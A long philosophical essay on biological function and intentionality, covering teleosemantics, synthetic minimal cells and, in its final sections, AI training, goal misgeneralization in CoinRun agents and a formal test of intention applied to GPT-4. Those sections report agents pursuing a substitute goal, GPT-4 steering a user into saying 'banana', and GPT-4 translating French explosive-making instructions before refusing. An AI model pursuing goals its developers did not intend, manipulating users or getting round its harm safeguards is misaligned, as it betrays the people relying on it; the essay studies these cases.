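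Neander replied that this is too simple when selection works over many rounds. When selection makes one useful trait common, a further improvement can arise in more individuals. Nanay also accepts that Dennett might need to explain only why intentionality exists in the human population, not why any particular person has it. This objection therefore isn't enough to defeat Dennett.

Nanay's second objection is that even if natural selection helps to explain human intentionality, it doesn't follow that that intentionality is derived. He gives the example of his white shirt, which is still white partly because he didn't spill coffee on it that morning. Nobody would say that its colour derives from his drinking carefully. Nanay thinks that an artifact depends on its designer in a stronger way. A corkscrew's function is to open bottles simply because somebody designed it to do that, although it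 will open them only if somebody knows how to use it.

Nanay argues that selection can't explain functions like this without circular reasoning. Suppose a biologist says your heart is for pumping blood because selection favoured earlier hearts for doing so. She first needs a reason to count your heart and the earlier ones as the same type of thing. If she defines hearts as organs for pumping blood, she has assumed what she wanted to explain. She can't define them by shape, because hearts differ greatly between fish and crocodiles, and a badly malformed heart is still a heart. Descent isn't enough to define a type either, since an eagle's wing descends from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian but isn't a foreleg. She could count only recent ancestors, but Nanay thinks how far back she should go depends on when the limb's function changed.

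The shirt is a good example, but the circularity argument would count equally against saying that hearts are for pumping blood because of past selection, which is an ordinary claim on the selected-effects account. A biologist can also avoid the circularity by starting from a line of descent instead of a type. She can ask what kept the eagle's forelimbs from disappearing over the last million years, and answer that they enabled its ancestors to fly.

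### Where a state came from and what it is about

Fred Adams, a philosopher at the University of Delaware, made a related distinction in a comment on *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH*. A state is *causally* derived if some process produced it, and *semantically* derived if another mind gave it its meaning. Every mind on Earth is causally derived, but Adams thinks the first one can't have been semantically derived, because no earlier mind existed to give it meaning.

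Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, use cars to show the difference. If nobody had invented the car, nobody would have mental images of cars. But your image of a car doesn't get its meaning from a decision by the inventors. They also point out that people can agree on what a white flag means because they can all see it, but they can't pick out a group of nerve cells in your brain and agree that its firing will mean "restaurant".

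Haugeland's definition makes the problem for Dennett clearer. Haugeland called intentionality derived only if it comes from the intentionality of something else with the *same content*. The word "milk" meets this condition because its users have thoughts about milk. Natural selection represents nothing, so it never had the content of your belief that the milk in your refrigerator has gone off. By this definition, your belief isn't derived from selection, even though selection helped build the brain that produced it.

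But the definition also causes trouble for Dennett's opponents. Suppose in 2290 the robot finds that a flood has cut off its route to a reservoir, and it plans a way round through the hills. The engineers, who died two centuries earlier, never thought about this flood or those hills. If derived content needs a source with the same content, the robot's plan doesn't get its content from them, though they may have given the robot some of the simpler concepts used in the plan.

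If the robot's states represent anything, then before it arrives it represents both reaching the reservoir and a route through the hills, and these representations guide its movements. It would then meet the three criteria for intention, none of which the coin detector meets, and the intention to go through the hills could only be the robot's own.

Adams and Aizawa also complain in *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) that Dennett's conclusion is hard to pin down. He seems to them to argue both that humans have only derived intentionality and that there is no distinction between original and derived intentionality. If there is no distinction between the two, it means little to say that human intentionality is derived. Dennett is perhaps best read as showing what follows from his opponents' distinction.

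Menary (2010) objects that Adams and Aizawa require thinking to involve underived content but have no theory of what gives a state that content. Even if they show that evolution doesn't give our thoughts their meanings, they still have to explain what does.

### Teleosemantics and the frog

Teleosemantics is meant to answer that question. Its leading defenders include Millikan, Neander and the British philosopher David Papineau. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it as an attempt to explain how mental states can be about things. Its defenders say that what a state is about depends on its function, or on the function of the parts that use it. They usually rely on the selected-effects view of functions, which González de Prado and Saborido (2023) call the most popular account of purpose in biology.

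If an experimenter tosses Fodor's frog a lead pellet, certain cells in its eye respond as they would to a fly, and the frog may swallow the pellet. If we took the eye's signal to mean "fly or pellet or some other small dark moving thing", no signal would ever be wrong.

On a teleosemantic account, what the signal represents depends on why frogs have these cells. Earlier frogs with such cells left more offspring because the signals helped them catch food. Signals caused by pellets or drifting leaves didn't help. If the signal's function is to guide the tongue to food, then it misrepresents the pellet as food, by a standard that no human designer or user set.

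Defenders of teleosemantics disagree about what the signal means. Millikan thinks it means frog food, because the parts of the frog that use the signal needed food to do their jobs. Neander thinks it means something small, dark and moving, because that is what the cells respond to. On her view, the signal is still accurate when a pellet triggers it.

Dennett doesn't expect an exact answer. He describes a suggestion by the brain scientist Valentino Braitenberg about why so many animals have nerve cells that respond to left-right symmetry. Before there were buildings, almost the only things that looked symmetrical were other animals facing the viewer. The cells might therefore signal "somebody is looking at you". They might also signal a predator or, more broadly, a predator, rival or mate. Dennett thinks we can explain what the cells are useful for without choosing among these descriptions.

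Bennett denies that we need to appeal to evolution to identify an animal's mistakes. People attributed beliefs, including false ones, to animals long before Darwin. Suppose an animal sometimes eats a piece of bark that the wind blows past it. If it also has other ways of catching flies but ignores every other chance to eat bark, that is evidence that it wants flies and mistook the bark for a fly.

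A frog does poorly on this test. The American neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues noted in 1959 that a frog will starve among dead flies if none of them moves, so its behaviour is weak evidence that it has beliefs about flies or wants to eat them. Teleosemantics can still explain why the frog's eye has a signal for food, but having a signal with a function requires much less than having a belief.

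### Purposes of lineages and of individuals

Selection may also give purposes to the wrong thing. If a frog swallows a pellet and dies, natural selection changes how many frogs of its kind there are in later generations, but it doesn't correct that frog. Selection of this kind seems to give a purpose to a line of descent, such as the line of frogs' eyes, while a belief or an intention belongs to one individual.

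Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, makes a similar complaint. Evolution can explain why a population has eyes of a certain type, but explaining how one animal's eye develops and works requires looking at causes during that animal's life. Rama argues that teleosemantics either leaves this unexplained or treats an evolutionary explanation as if it were an explanation of development. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* defends a related distinction against Millikan. The brain mechanisms behind an intention may have a purpose because of evolution, but the intention's own purpose belongs to the agent's present activity and isn't reducible to the purpose of the mechanisms.

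A defender of teleosemantics can reply to Rama that the theory is about what a signal means, not how an eye grows. An individual thing can also get its function from its lineage, as the damaged recognition sequence in the tube of RNA did. These replies work for functions but are less convincing for intentions, because we want to know what this agent is aiming at now, and its ancestors may have had no such aim.

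Learning doesn't have this problem, because it changes the individual that made the mistake. In 1960 Jane and Lincoln Brower and a colleague gave live bumblebees to toads. After being stung, the toads refused both bumblebees and harmless robber flies that look like bumblebees. Natural selection had not made the flies dangerous, and no owner had told the toads what to avoid. A toad that refuses the fly is making a mistake because of its own experience.

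## A living cell with a designed genome

Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States have made bacteria that are partly engineered, like Dennett's coin detector, and partly a product of natural selection, like the frog's eye. They designed the genomes on a computer and built them from synthetic DNA, but nearly all the genes come from *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats.

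Gibson, Glass and colleagues (2010), in *Creation of a Bacterial Cell Controlled by a Chemically Synthesized Genome*, described the first of these bacteria, JCVI-syn1.0. Its genome has about 1.08 million base pairs and is almost an exact copy of the natural one. A company supplied the DNA in more than a thousand overlapping pieces. The researchers put these into yeast cells, which joined them into segments of about 10,000 base pairs, then about 100,000, and finally a complete genome. The researchers also added four "watermarks", sequences that do nothing for the cell but identify its genome as synthetic.

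The researchers synthesized only the genome. They transplanted it into living cells of a related species, *Mycoplasma capricolum*, which already had membranes, ribosomes and enzymes. The recipient cells lost their own genome and began making proteins from the synthetic one. In every experiment, colonies grew only if the researchers supplied both a genome and recipient cells.

After thirty divisions a recipient cell has about a billion descendants, so hardly any of them can still contain one of its original proteins. But older ribosomes made the proteins for each new ribosome, in an unbroken series going back to the recipient. Lewontin made a similar point about the egg. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, note that nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch.

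One early version of the genome produced no colonies. The researchers traced the failure to a single missing base pair in *dnaA*, a gene the cell needs to copy its chromosome. The recipient cells presumably had some working DnaA protein at first, but they couldn't make more from the faulty gene. Von Neumann's automaton would fail in the same way if its tape described the copier incorrectly.

The finished genome also contained a transposon that was not part of the design. Transposons are pieces of DNA that can insert themselves into new places, and, like the SR chromosome in fruit flies, they can spread without helping the organism that carries them. This one had probably jumped into one of the segments while that segment was in *E. coli*. It interrupted a gene that the cell could do without.

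### A genome with as few genes as possible

In the longer term, the team wanted to make a cell so simple that biologists could work out what every gene does. In *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (2016), Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues first tried to design one from what biologists already knew. They divided the designed genome into eight segments and tested each in a cell with the other seven-eighths of its genome from syn1.0. Only one segment produced living cells, and those grew poorly.

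They then inserted a transposon at random places in the genomes of many cells and looked at which interruptions the cells survived. Of the 901 genes in syn1.0, they classed 240 as essential and 432 as non-essential. Cells missing one of the remaining 229 could live but grew more slowly. This information wasn't enough, because two genes can sometimes do the same job. A cell can then lose either gene without harm but die if it loses both.

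After three more rounds of design and testing, the researchers had JCVI-syn3.0, with 531,560 base pairs and 473 genes. Its genome is smaller than that of any known natural organism that can grow on its own. The cells double in number about every three hours, compared with every hour for syn1.0. Syn3.0 kept 16 of the 18 genes the researchers listed under DNA replication but only 6 of the 14 under DNA repair, and it lost all 73 under mobile elements and defences against foreign DNA.

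The researchers could not assign a specific function to 149 of the 473 genes, or almost a third. For 79 of these, according to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*, they could not name even a broad category. Biologists have since worked out what many of them do. In *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 15 per cent of the protein-coding genes still had unknown functions, and used computer comparisons to predict the functions of about a quarter of those. One essential protein, for example, resembles proteins that carry sugars across membranes.

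The genes with unknown functions make it hard to explain the cell's parts by what the designers wanted. The designers kept these genes because cells without them died or grew slowly. So they intended each gene to help keep the cell alive, but they couldn't intend it to do so in any particular way. If biologists find that the essential protein carries sugar, they will have discovered a function that the designers didn't know about.

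Past selection may not give the right answer either. Mushegian and colleagues found that several of the unknown proteins are related to parts of bacterial immune systems. Suppose selection favoured one of these genes in wild mycoplasmas because it protected them from viruses. A cell in a clean laboratory broth presumably has no viruses to fight. If it still needs the gene, the gene must be doing something else.

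### Two thousand generations in the laboratory

Selection continues to act on these cells after they are built. In *Evolution of a minimal cell*, Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues (2023) grew four populations of syn3B, a version of the minimal cell with 493 genes, and four of syn1.0 for 300 days. Each day they moved 1 per cent of every culture into fresh broth, where the cells multiplied about a hundredfold. This required log₂ 101, or about 6.7, doublings a day, for a total of roughly 2,000 generations.

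To measure fitness, the researchers grew each strain for a day in the same tube as a labelled strain of syn1.0 and compared how many times each had doubled. At the start, the minimal cell's fitness was 53 per cent lower than that of syn1.0, so it doubled slightly less than once each time its competitor doubled twice. By the end, its fitness was 99.8 per cent of the original syn1.0 strain's, a difference too small for the experiment to detect. The syn1.0 populations had also improved, but the minimal cell had adapted 39 per cent faster.

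The minimal cell mutated often, making about 3 errors per 100 million bases copied. Its rate was about the same as syn1.0's, even though it had lost eight repair genes. No other cellular organism has a higher recorded rate. The researchers calculated that new mutations would have hit every position in the genome more than 250 times over the experiment.

The gene *ftsZ* was one of the genes that changed repeatedly. Its protein gathers at the middle of a cell and determines where the cell pinches in two. *M. mycoides* can live without the gene but divides irregularly, so the designers had put it back, along with 18 others, to make the minimal cell easier to grow. In several populations, mutations cut the end off the FtsZ protein. When the researchers put one such mutation into the original minimal cell, its fitness rose by 14 per cent.

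The purpose of the end of the FtsZ protein depends on whose choices, or which history, we consider. The designers wanted the whole protein so that the cells would divide regularly. FtsZ is common among bacteria and archaea, and over their long history selection presumably favoured the whole protein for its part in division. In the laboratory, however, selection favoured cells without its end. In 1994, Godfrey-Smith proposed that only fairly recent selection counts towards a trait's function. If that is right, the end of the protein lost its function at some point during those 300 days, although the original cells in the researchers' freezer still have the whole protein. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics find such accounts too vague about when a function begins or ends.

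It isn't clear which effect of the mutation was selected *for*, in Sober's sense. The shorter protein may have been an advantage in itself, or the mutation may have helped by reducing the activity of two neighbouring genes. The mutation helped both syn1.0 and minimal cells but made syn1.0 cells larger and minimal cells smaller, so neither larger nor smaller size can explain the benefit in both.

### The organisational account

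Some philosophers would explain the parts of the cell by how they help maintain it now. They often start with Immanuel Kant, who compared living things with watches in his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). One wheel of a watch moves another but doesn't produce it, and a watch can't replace a missing wheel. A tree, however, produces its leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive. Kant concluded that the parts of a living thing are both means and ends for one another. But he didn't think this proved that nature really contains purposes. He held that humans can't help understanding living things this way because of the limits of their minds.

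In 2009, Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno proposed a definition of function that turns Kant's idea into a claim about causes. On their organisational account, a part of a system has a function if it meets three conditions:

1. The part helps to maintain the organisation of the system.
2. That organisation helps to produce and maintain the part.
3. The system has different parts, which it produces and which help to maintain it in different ways.

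A heart meets the first two conditions because it pumps blood round the body, and that blood brings oxygen to the heart's own cells. The thumping sound does nothing to keep the heart or the body going. The third condition excludes things like a candle flame, which maintains itself by melting and vaporising the wax that feeds it but doesn't produce parts with different jobs.

The ribosomes in the minimal cell make proteins, including those the cell uses to build more ribosomes. Proteins in its membrane bring in the sugar that powers this work. On the organisational account, all these parts have functions, and so do the essential genes whose roles are still unknown. The watermarks in syn1.0 have no function on this account, because they serve only the designers and contribute nothing to the cell that copies them.

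On this view, copying serves a purpose of the cell rather than of the DNA. A DNA molecule by itself doesn't maintain anything. In a polymerase chain reaction, the copies do nothing to produce or preserve the enzyme, which a technician has to supply. The shortened RNA in Spiegelman's tubes didn't help make the replicase that copied it either. A photocopier has many different parts, but none produces the others, and a technician has to replace a worn drum. The view also implies that Bedau's clay crystals have no functions, which is an advantage for anyone who thinks that nothing in a lifeless world could be *for* something.

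The account also plausibly implies that a useful new trait has a function from the start, as when Dong and Piccinini's mutant bacterium first digests the unfamiliar sugar.

None of this implies that the cell intends to copy its DNA. Bacteria typically start copying when enough DnaA protein has gathered at a particular place on the chromosome, which doesn't require anything in the cell to represent the finished copy.

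### Copying for the next generation

But copying DNA may not maintain the cell that does it. A man's sperm do nothing to keep him alive, and most of his nerve cells stopped copying their DNA before he was born, yet they can last for decades. When a cell copies its whole genome, it uses energy and materials to make a second set of DNA that it doesn't need for itself. Under the first condition, copying DNA for offspring therefore seems to have no function. This is awkward for a theory of biological function, since reproduction is one of the main things biologists want to explain.

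Saborido, Mossio and Moreno answered this objection in 2011. They argued that a parent and its offspring together form a self-maintaining system that outlasts either of them. Copying DNA helps maintain this larger system, which in turn produces the copying enzymes in each new generation. They saw no reason why the organisation that matters should end with one individual's life.

This works well for bacteria. When a minimal cell divides, its two daughter cells share its membrane and ribosomes, and the organisation never stops and restarts. It's harder to apply to animals. A fertilised human egg has no heart or lungs, so the organisation that keeps an adult alive has to develop again from something much simpler.

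Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez (2016) raised a different problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a challenge to whether the organisational account is distinct. A cell was produced with the help of earlier polymerases, not the one now copying its DNA. To explain why today's polymerase has a function, someone who appeals to the larger system must therefore mention what earlier polymerases did. That is very close to Wright's account, on which a thing has a function if it is there because of what it does. The organisational account was supposed to avoid this reliance on the past.

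Artiga and Martínez are right about the history, but this history need not include selection. In a population of identical minimal cells that never mutated, selection would have no variation to act on, but in every generation copying would still help to produce cells that can copy. Even if the population had always been like this, copying would have a function on the organisational account, though not on the selected-effects account.

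FtsZ also helps cells divide, so its function depends on the reply about generations. If that reply succeeds, the end of the protein could have a function in the original minimal cell because it helps the cell divide regularly. The faster growth of a mutant without that end wouldn't matter, because on the organisational account a part's function depends on what it contributes to its own cell.

### Organisms and machines

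Hutchison and colleagues compare a genome to a cell's operating system and to software that biologists can read. In "Organisms ≠ Machines" (2013), the philosopher Daniel Nicholson argued against treating organisms as machines. He accepted that both have purposes but thought that a machine's purposes come from outside it. López-Díaz and Gershenson explain that, in his view, a designer or user decides what a hammer, thermostat or engine is for, while the parts of an organism help to maintain the system they work in.

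By this standard the minimal cell is an organism, even though people designed its genome. Researchers use it for their own ends, as a farmer uses a cow, but its ribosomes also work to keep the cell going. So the cell has purposes of its own as well as those researchers give it.

López-Díaz and Gershenson add that this contrast doesn't separate every organism from every possible machine. Dennett's survival robot might be able to make spare parts and replace its own worn-out ones, including the parts that make the spares. It would then meet the conditions of the organisational account. A defender of the account can accept that such a robot would have purposes of its own, because the conditions concern how the parts depend on one another, not what they are made of or who first assembled them.

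Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, objects to any attempt to explain the purposes of organisms by modelling them on artifacts, as Rosenblueth and his colleagues did with torpedoes and Mayr did with the genetic program. Nahas argues that an artifact has a purpose only because some agent made it or uses it for an end, so anyone who treats an organism as an artifact but leaves out the agent has left out the source of the purpose. On this view, we should explain artifacts by the goals of agents rather than the reverse.

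This is a good objection to treating a torpedo's purpose as something that needs no further explanation. It is less effective against the selected-effects account, whose defenders think a history of selection can give something a function without an agent. Nahas would have to show that it can't.

In Nahas's own view, organisms are agents, because each pursues a way of life through many goal-directed activities. That seems right for a jay or a salmon, but it is harder to apply to the minimal cell, which can't move and depends on a rich broth that people prepare for it. Its designers also removed more than half of the genes they had classed under regulation. The cell still maintains itself, but if it too has a way of life, calling it an agent can't mean much more than that it keeps itself alive.

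### From purposes to interests

Many people would say that drought is bad for a tree, although a tree presumably feels nothing. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), the philosopher Paul Taylor argued that every living thing has a good of its own, because its activities tend towards its growth, survival and reproduction, and that people should take this good into account. If having purposes is enough to have interests, the minimal cell seems to have interests, and a photocopier may have them too.

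John Basl and Ronald Sandler considered this problem in "The Good of Non-Sentient Entities", a 2013 paper on synthetic organisms. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Organisms without feelings, such as trees, can have a good of their own.
2. What is good for such an organism depends on what its parts and processes are for.
3. Its parts and processes are for the effects that explain why selection favoured them.
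4. People also select the parts of synthetic organisms and ordinary artifacts for their effects.
5. Synthetic organisms and ordinary artifacts therefore have a good of their own too.

The minimal cell makes it hard to avoid concluding that a machine can have a good of its own. If a wild mycoplasma has one, it would be strange to deny one to a cell with half its genes and much the same chemistry just because people chose which genes to keep. But if selection by people can give the cell a good, it can apparently do the same for a photocopier, and a paper jam would then be bad for the machine itself as well as for the office worker.

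Basl and Sandler accepted this result. They distinguished having a good from having a moral claim on anyone, which makes the result less absurd than it sounds. A person could agree that paper jams are bad for photocopiers and still owe photocopiers nothing. But she would then need a separate reason to think she owes something to trees. In *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), Basl used the comparison with artifacts to argue against the view that all living things matter morally.

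The argument may also apply to more than artifacts. The SR chromosome has the selected-effects function of destroying Y-bearing sperm, which harms the flies that carry it. If having such a function were enough to have a good of one's own, then destroying those sperm would be good for SR, and a gene that suppressed SR would harm it. Basl and Sandler could reply that only a whole with suitably organised parts has a good of its own. But SR's three inversions do work together, so Basl and Sandler would need to say what kind of organisation is enough.

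One could also deny the third step and say that only self-maintaining things have a good of their own. This excludes photocopiers and includes trees and minimal cells. In "Teleology and Biocentrism" (2017), the philosopher Sune Holm discussed replacing Basl and Sandler's account of purpose with an organisational one. But he argued that defenders of Taylor's view would still have to explain why purposes of any kind matter morally. The fact that a system keeps itself going doesn't by itself show that continuing would be better for it.

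Reproduction is also a problem for this response. Pacific salmon use up their bodies swimming upstream to breed, and they die soon afterwards. On the organisational account, breeding has a function only because it maintains a system that includes the next generation. It is hard to see how breeding serves the salmon's own good. So a function that belongs to a lineage isn't necessarily an interest of the individual.

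Other philosophers think that having interests requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that a stone has no interests because it cannot suffer, so nothing we do to it could affect its welfare. By this standard, a tree needs water only in the sense that an engine needs oil. Some philosophers base interests on desires instead, but there is no good evidence that a bacterium has desires or feelings.

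Requiring sentience conflicts with what many people say about trees, but it explains most clearly why interests matter, since suffering is bad for the one who suffers whatever purpose it serves. It is also compatible with every account of function, so biologists can still discover what the minimal cell's genes are for, and a researcher who pours a flask of the cells down the sink does them no wrong.

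## AI systems shaped by training

The designers of the minimal cell kept some genes without knowing what those genes did. People who build neural networks decide even less about the parts. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a picture of a game, into an output, such as a move, through a long series of simple calculations. The calculations depend on numbers called weights, and a large network has billions of them. At first the weights are random, so the outputs are useless.

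Developers decide how the calculations fit together, what the network will train on and what counts as success. A training program then adjusts the weights. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train game-playing agents, it repeats roughly these steps millions of times:

1. The network receives a picture of the game and gives each possible move a probability. The computer picks a move accordingly.
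2. The game awards points, called reward, for whatever the developers have decided to reward.
3. The training program compares the reward that follows with the reward it predicted.
4. It changes the weights slightly, so that moves followed by more reward than predicted become more likely.

If jumping over gaps brings more reward, training tends to change the weights until the network does it, even though nobody wrote an instruction to jump.

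Training a network has more in common with an animal's learning than with engineering design or natural selection. Like learning, it usually changes one individual in response to what its actions bring about. An engineer decides what each part of a coin detector will do, but not what each part of a trained network will do. Natural selection acts on populations whose members reproduce and compete, whereas a network in training usually has no offspring or rivals. Mutations also happen whether or not they are useful, while the training program estimates which small changes would help.

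### Whether training gives parts a function

Suppose some of a network's weights make it jump when there is a gap ahead, and they have their present values because jumping over gaps led to reward. On Wright's account, this history is enough to make jumping over gaps their function. Dretske thought the same kind of history could give an animal's inner states a meaning of their own.

Defenders of selected effects disagree about how much a function requires, so they should disagree about trained networks. Roloff requires copying. Each adjusted network could count as a slightly altered copy of the one before, but only one exists at a time, so it has no competitors. Garson doesn't require copying, since his theory also covers connections between brain cells. Training strengthens or weakens the connections in a network according to what they contribute to reward, so anyone who accepts Garson's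 view of brains has little reason to deny functions to the parts of a trained network.

A language model is a network that learns to predict the next item in a sequence, usually of words. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained one only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, although nobody had programmed it to keep track of the board, and its behaviour changed when the researchers altered this representation. If the representation formed because it improved the predictions, then its function is plausibly to keep track of the board.

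The philosopher Grindrod goes further by applying Millikan's theory of language to language models. On this theory, a word is about something when it does its job through a mapping between the word and the world. Grindrod argues that language models produce words by using a mapping between their internal states and the world, so their words are about things too. Freire and colleagues point out that even if this is right, it doesn't show that a model uses the mapping intentionally or has a mind. Similarly, the signal in a frog's eye can have a function without the frog having a belief.

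### The agent that ran past the coin

An early experiment shows how far the goal a network pursues can differ from the one its developers intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only thing that scores points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

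Three things that usually go together come apart here:

- The developers' purpose was for the agent to collect coins, wherever they are.
- The effect that training rewarded was touching the coin.
- The goal that the agent pursued was to reach the right-hand end.

By Sober's test, training rewarded touching the coin rather than reaching the end, because the game would have given points for touching a coin in the middle of a level and none for reaching an empty corner. But no training level had a coin in the middle, so an agent that ran right scored as well as one that looked for coins. On the selected-effects account, the weights that make the agent run right still have the function of getting coins, because that is why training strengthened them. This function differs from the agent's goal, as it does for Wright's plankton.

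The researchers ran further tests, which favoured "move right" over another possible goal, reaching a tall wall. They also found that the actor, the part of the system that chooses the moves, had learned a direction, while the critic, the part that predicts how much reward will follow, had learned a location. So it may be too simple to say that the system as a whole had a single goal.

In another of their games, the agent scored only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless. Langosco and colleagues compare this to people, who evolved through the success of their ancestors' genes but care more about food and love than about having as many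 descendants as possible.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, confirmed its main result and found that more varied training helps. When they placed coins anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level. Langosco and colleagues had already found a large improvement when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins.

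How often an agent gets the coin can be a misleading measure of its goal, because an agent that ignores coins still runs into many of them. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may just mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

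*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a training method meant to keep an agent's score close to the best possible, even on the levels where it does worst. The agents that failed were still skilled enough to pursue a substitute goal, so incompetence doesn't explain their low scores.

### Measuring which goal a system has

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formula for deciding whether a failing system is pursuing another goal or is simply not pursuing one. An observer lists some goals the system might have and some fixed rules it might be following without any goal. The observer then works out how probable the observed behaviour, τ, would be on each hypothesis:

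*p*(τ, if it has a goal) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) × *p*(*R*)

*p*(τ, if it has none) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) × *p*(*d*)

Here *R* stands for each possible goal and *d* for each possible rule. If the first total is larger on average and the system scores badly, it has learned the wrong goal.

Suppose an observer thinks that "get the coin" and "reach the end" are equally likely goals for an agent. An agent that wanted the coin would run past it 1 per cent of the time, and one that wanted to reach the end would do so 80 per cent of the time. The probability that an agent with one of these goals runs past the coin is then 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.405. If a system that moved at random would do so only once in a thousand runs, the behaviour is much better evidence for a goal than for none. If the agent has one of the two goals, the probability that it is to reach the end is 0.4 ÷ 0.405, or about 99 per cent.

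This proposal expresses Dennett's intentional stance as a calculation. The result depends on which goals and rules the observer listed and how likely the observer thought each was beforehand. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also notes that the proposal has no formal threshold for a low score.

### A formal definition of intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define the intention with which an agent acts. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed anyway, another action would be at least as good for the agent.

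For example, suppose the office worker who needs copies of the minutes values having them at 5 and the trip to the photocopier at −1.

- If she makes the copies, the result is worth 5 − 1 = 4.
- If she stays at her desk, it is worth 0.
- If she stays at her desk and a colleague is certain to make the copies, it is worth 5.

Since 5 is at least as good as 4, she intends to have the copies. She also knows that copying uses up toner, but she doesn't intend to use it up, because staying at her desk would still be worth 0 if the toner were going to run down anyway.

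The formal version uses a model of the agent's choices, the events they affect, and the value of each result to the agent, called utility. A policy, π, is a rule for what to do in each situation. An agent with policy π intends a set of outcomes *O* if there is another policy, π′, and a set of outcomes *Y* that includes *O*, such that

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ when *Y* happens as it would under π,

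and no smaller set than *Y* would satisfy this. In the example, *Y* contains only the copies, and 4 ≤ 5. A set with both the copies and the toner would also satisfy the inequality, but the copies are enough by themselves, so the last condition leaves out the toner.

The definition uses sets because people often have several reasons for acting. Suppose a woman gives to charity because it helps others, impresses her friends and reduces her tax. The gift costs her 5 and each benefit is worth 4, so giving is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If she kept her money and was guaranteed one of the benefits anyway, she would get 4, which is less than she gets by giving, but any two would get her 8, which is more. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. The charity also puts her on its mailing list, but that isn't part of any such pair, so she doesn't intend it.

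The full definition also allows an agent to intend an outcome in some circumstances and not in others. Suppose an app chooses videos to keep people watching. If a viewer falls asleep and the video keeps playing, the app didn't intend this, because it would have happened whatever the app had chosen.

Ward and colleagues calculate all this from the agent's own picture of the world. In an old philosophical example, a man sets out to murder his uncle but is so nervous that he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian. Although the pedestrian turns out to be the uncle he wanted dead, the man didn't intend this death.

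Researchers usually don't know what a network values or how it represents the world, so the second definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* relies on behaviour. A researcher guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system changes its policy. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree for a system that would find the best policy after any change in its environment, and that prefers its policy to the alternative only when its policy is strictly better.

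They applied this test to the CoinRun agents. When researchers put a coin directly in front of the original agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so it hadn't intended to get the coin. An agent with more varied training took the coin and stopped heading for the end, so it had intended to get the coin.

They also tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They told it to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed if the user suggested a banana straight away, but kept hinting if the user suggested an apple. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

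Another test was less convincing. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with the explosive until the added sentence named it. The sentence may also have changed how GPT-4 balanced being helpful against avoiding harm. Either way, telling a model that an outcome has already happened can change more than the model's information about that outcome.

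### Applying the definition to an enzyme and a thermostat

DNA polymerase gives different results depending on which outcome a researcher guarantees. If later repair enzymes were certain to correct every error, polymerase would still cut out mismatched bases, so it doesn't intend an accurate copy. But if the researcher made sure that the end of the new strand always fitted the template, polymerase would cut about a tenth as often as it does after a wrong base. That looks like a change in behaviour, so perhaps it intends a good fit.

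The thermostat has the same problem. If a lamp keeps its sensor at 20°C, the thermostat leaves the heating off, so it seems to have intended the sensor to be warm.

On a stricter reading of the definition, one could argue that neither system has changed its policy, since the thermostat still follows the same rule and only the temperature is different. The same argument applies to the language model. GPT-4's weights didn't change during the tests, so all its replies could count as the output of one enormous fixed rule. For their demonstrations, Ward and colleagues assumed that the policy had changed if the meaning of the reply had changed. By that standard, the thermostat's policy changed too.

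| System and guaranteed outcome | Does it act differently? | Does its rule change? | Does it represent the outcome and the means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA polymerase, accurate finished copy | No | No | No |
| DNA polymerase, well-fitting strand end | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat, sensor at 20°C | Yes | No | Perhaps the outcome, but not the means |
| GPT-4 with the banana instruction | Yes | Depends on whether the prompt counts as part of the rule | Probably |

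The range of changes a system can handle is a better guide to intention than a single test. A heating thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater will go on cooling a cold room. GPT-4 adapted when researchers changed the route to its goal of getting a user to say "banana". In one version, they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. It wrote that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first, and moved on to bananas once the user had. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition of intention covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it suits a system better the more that system resembles a rational agent.

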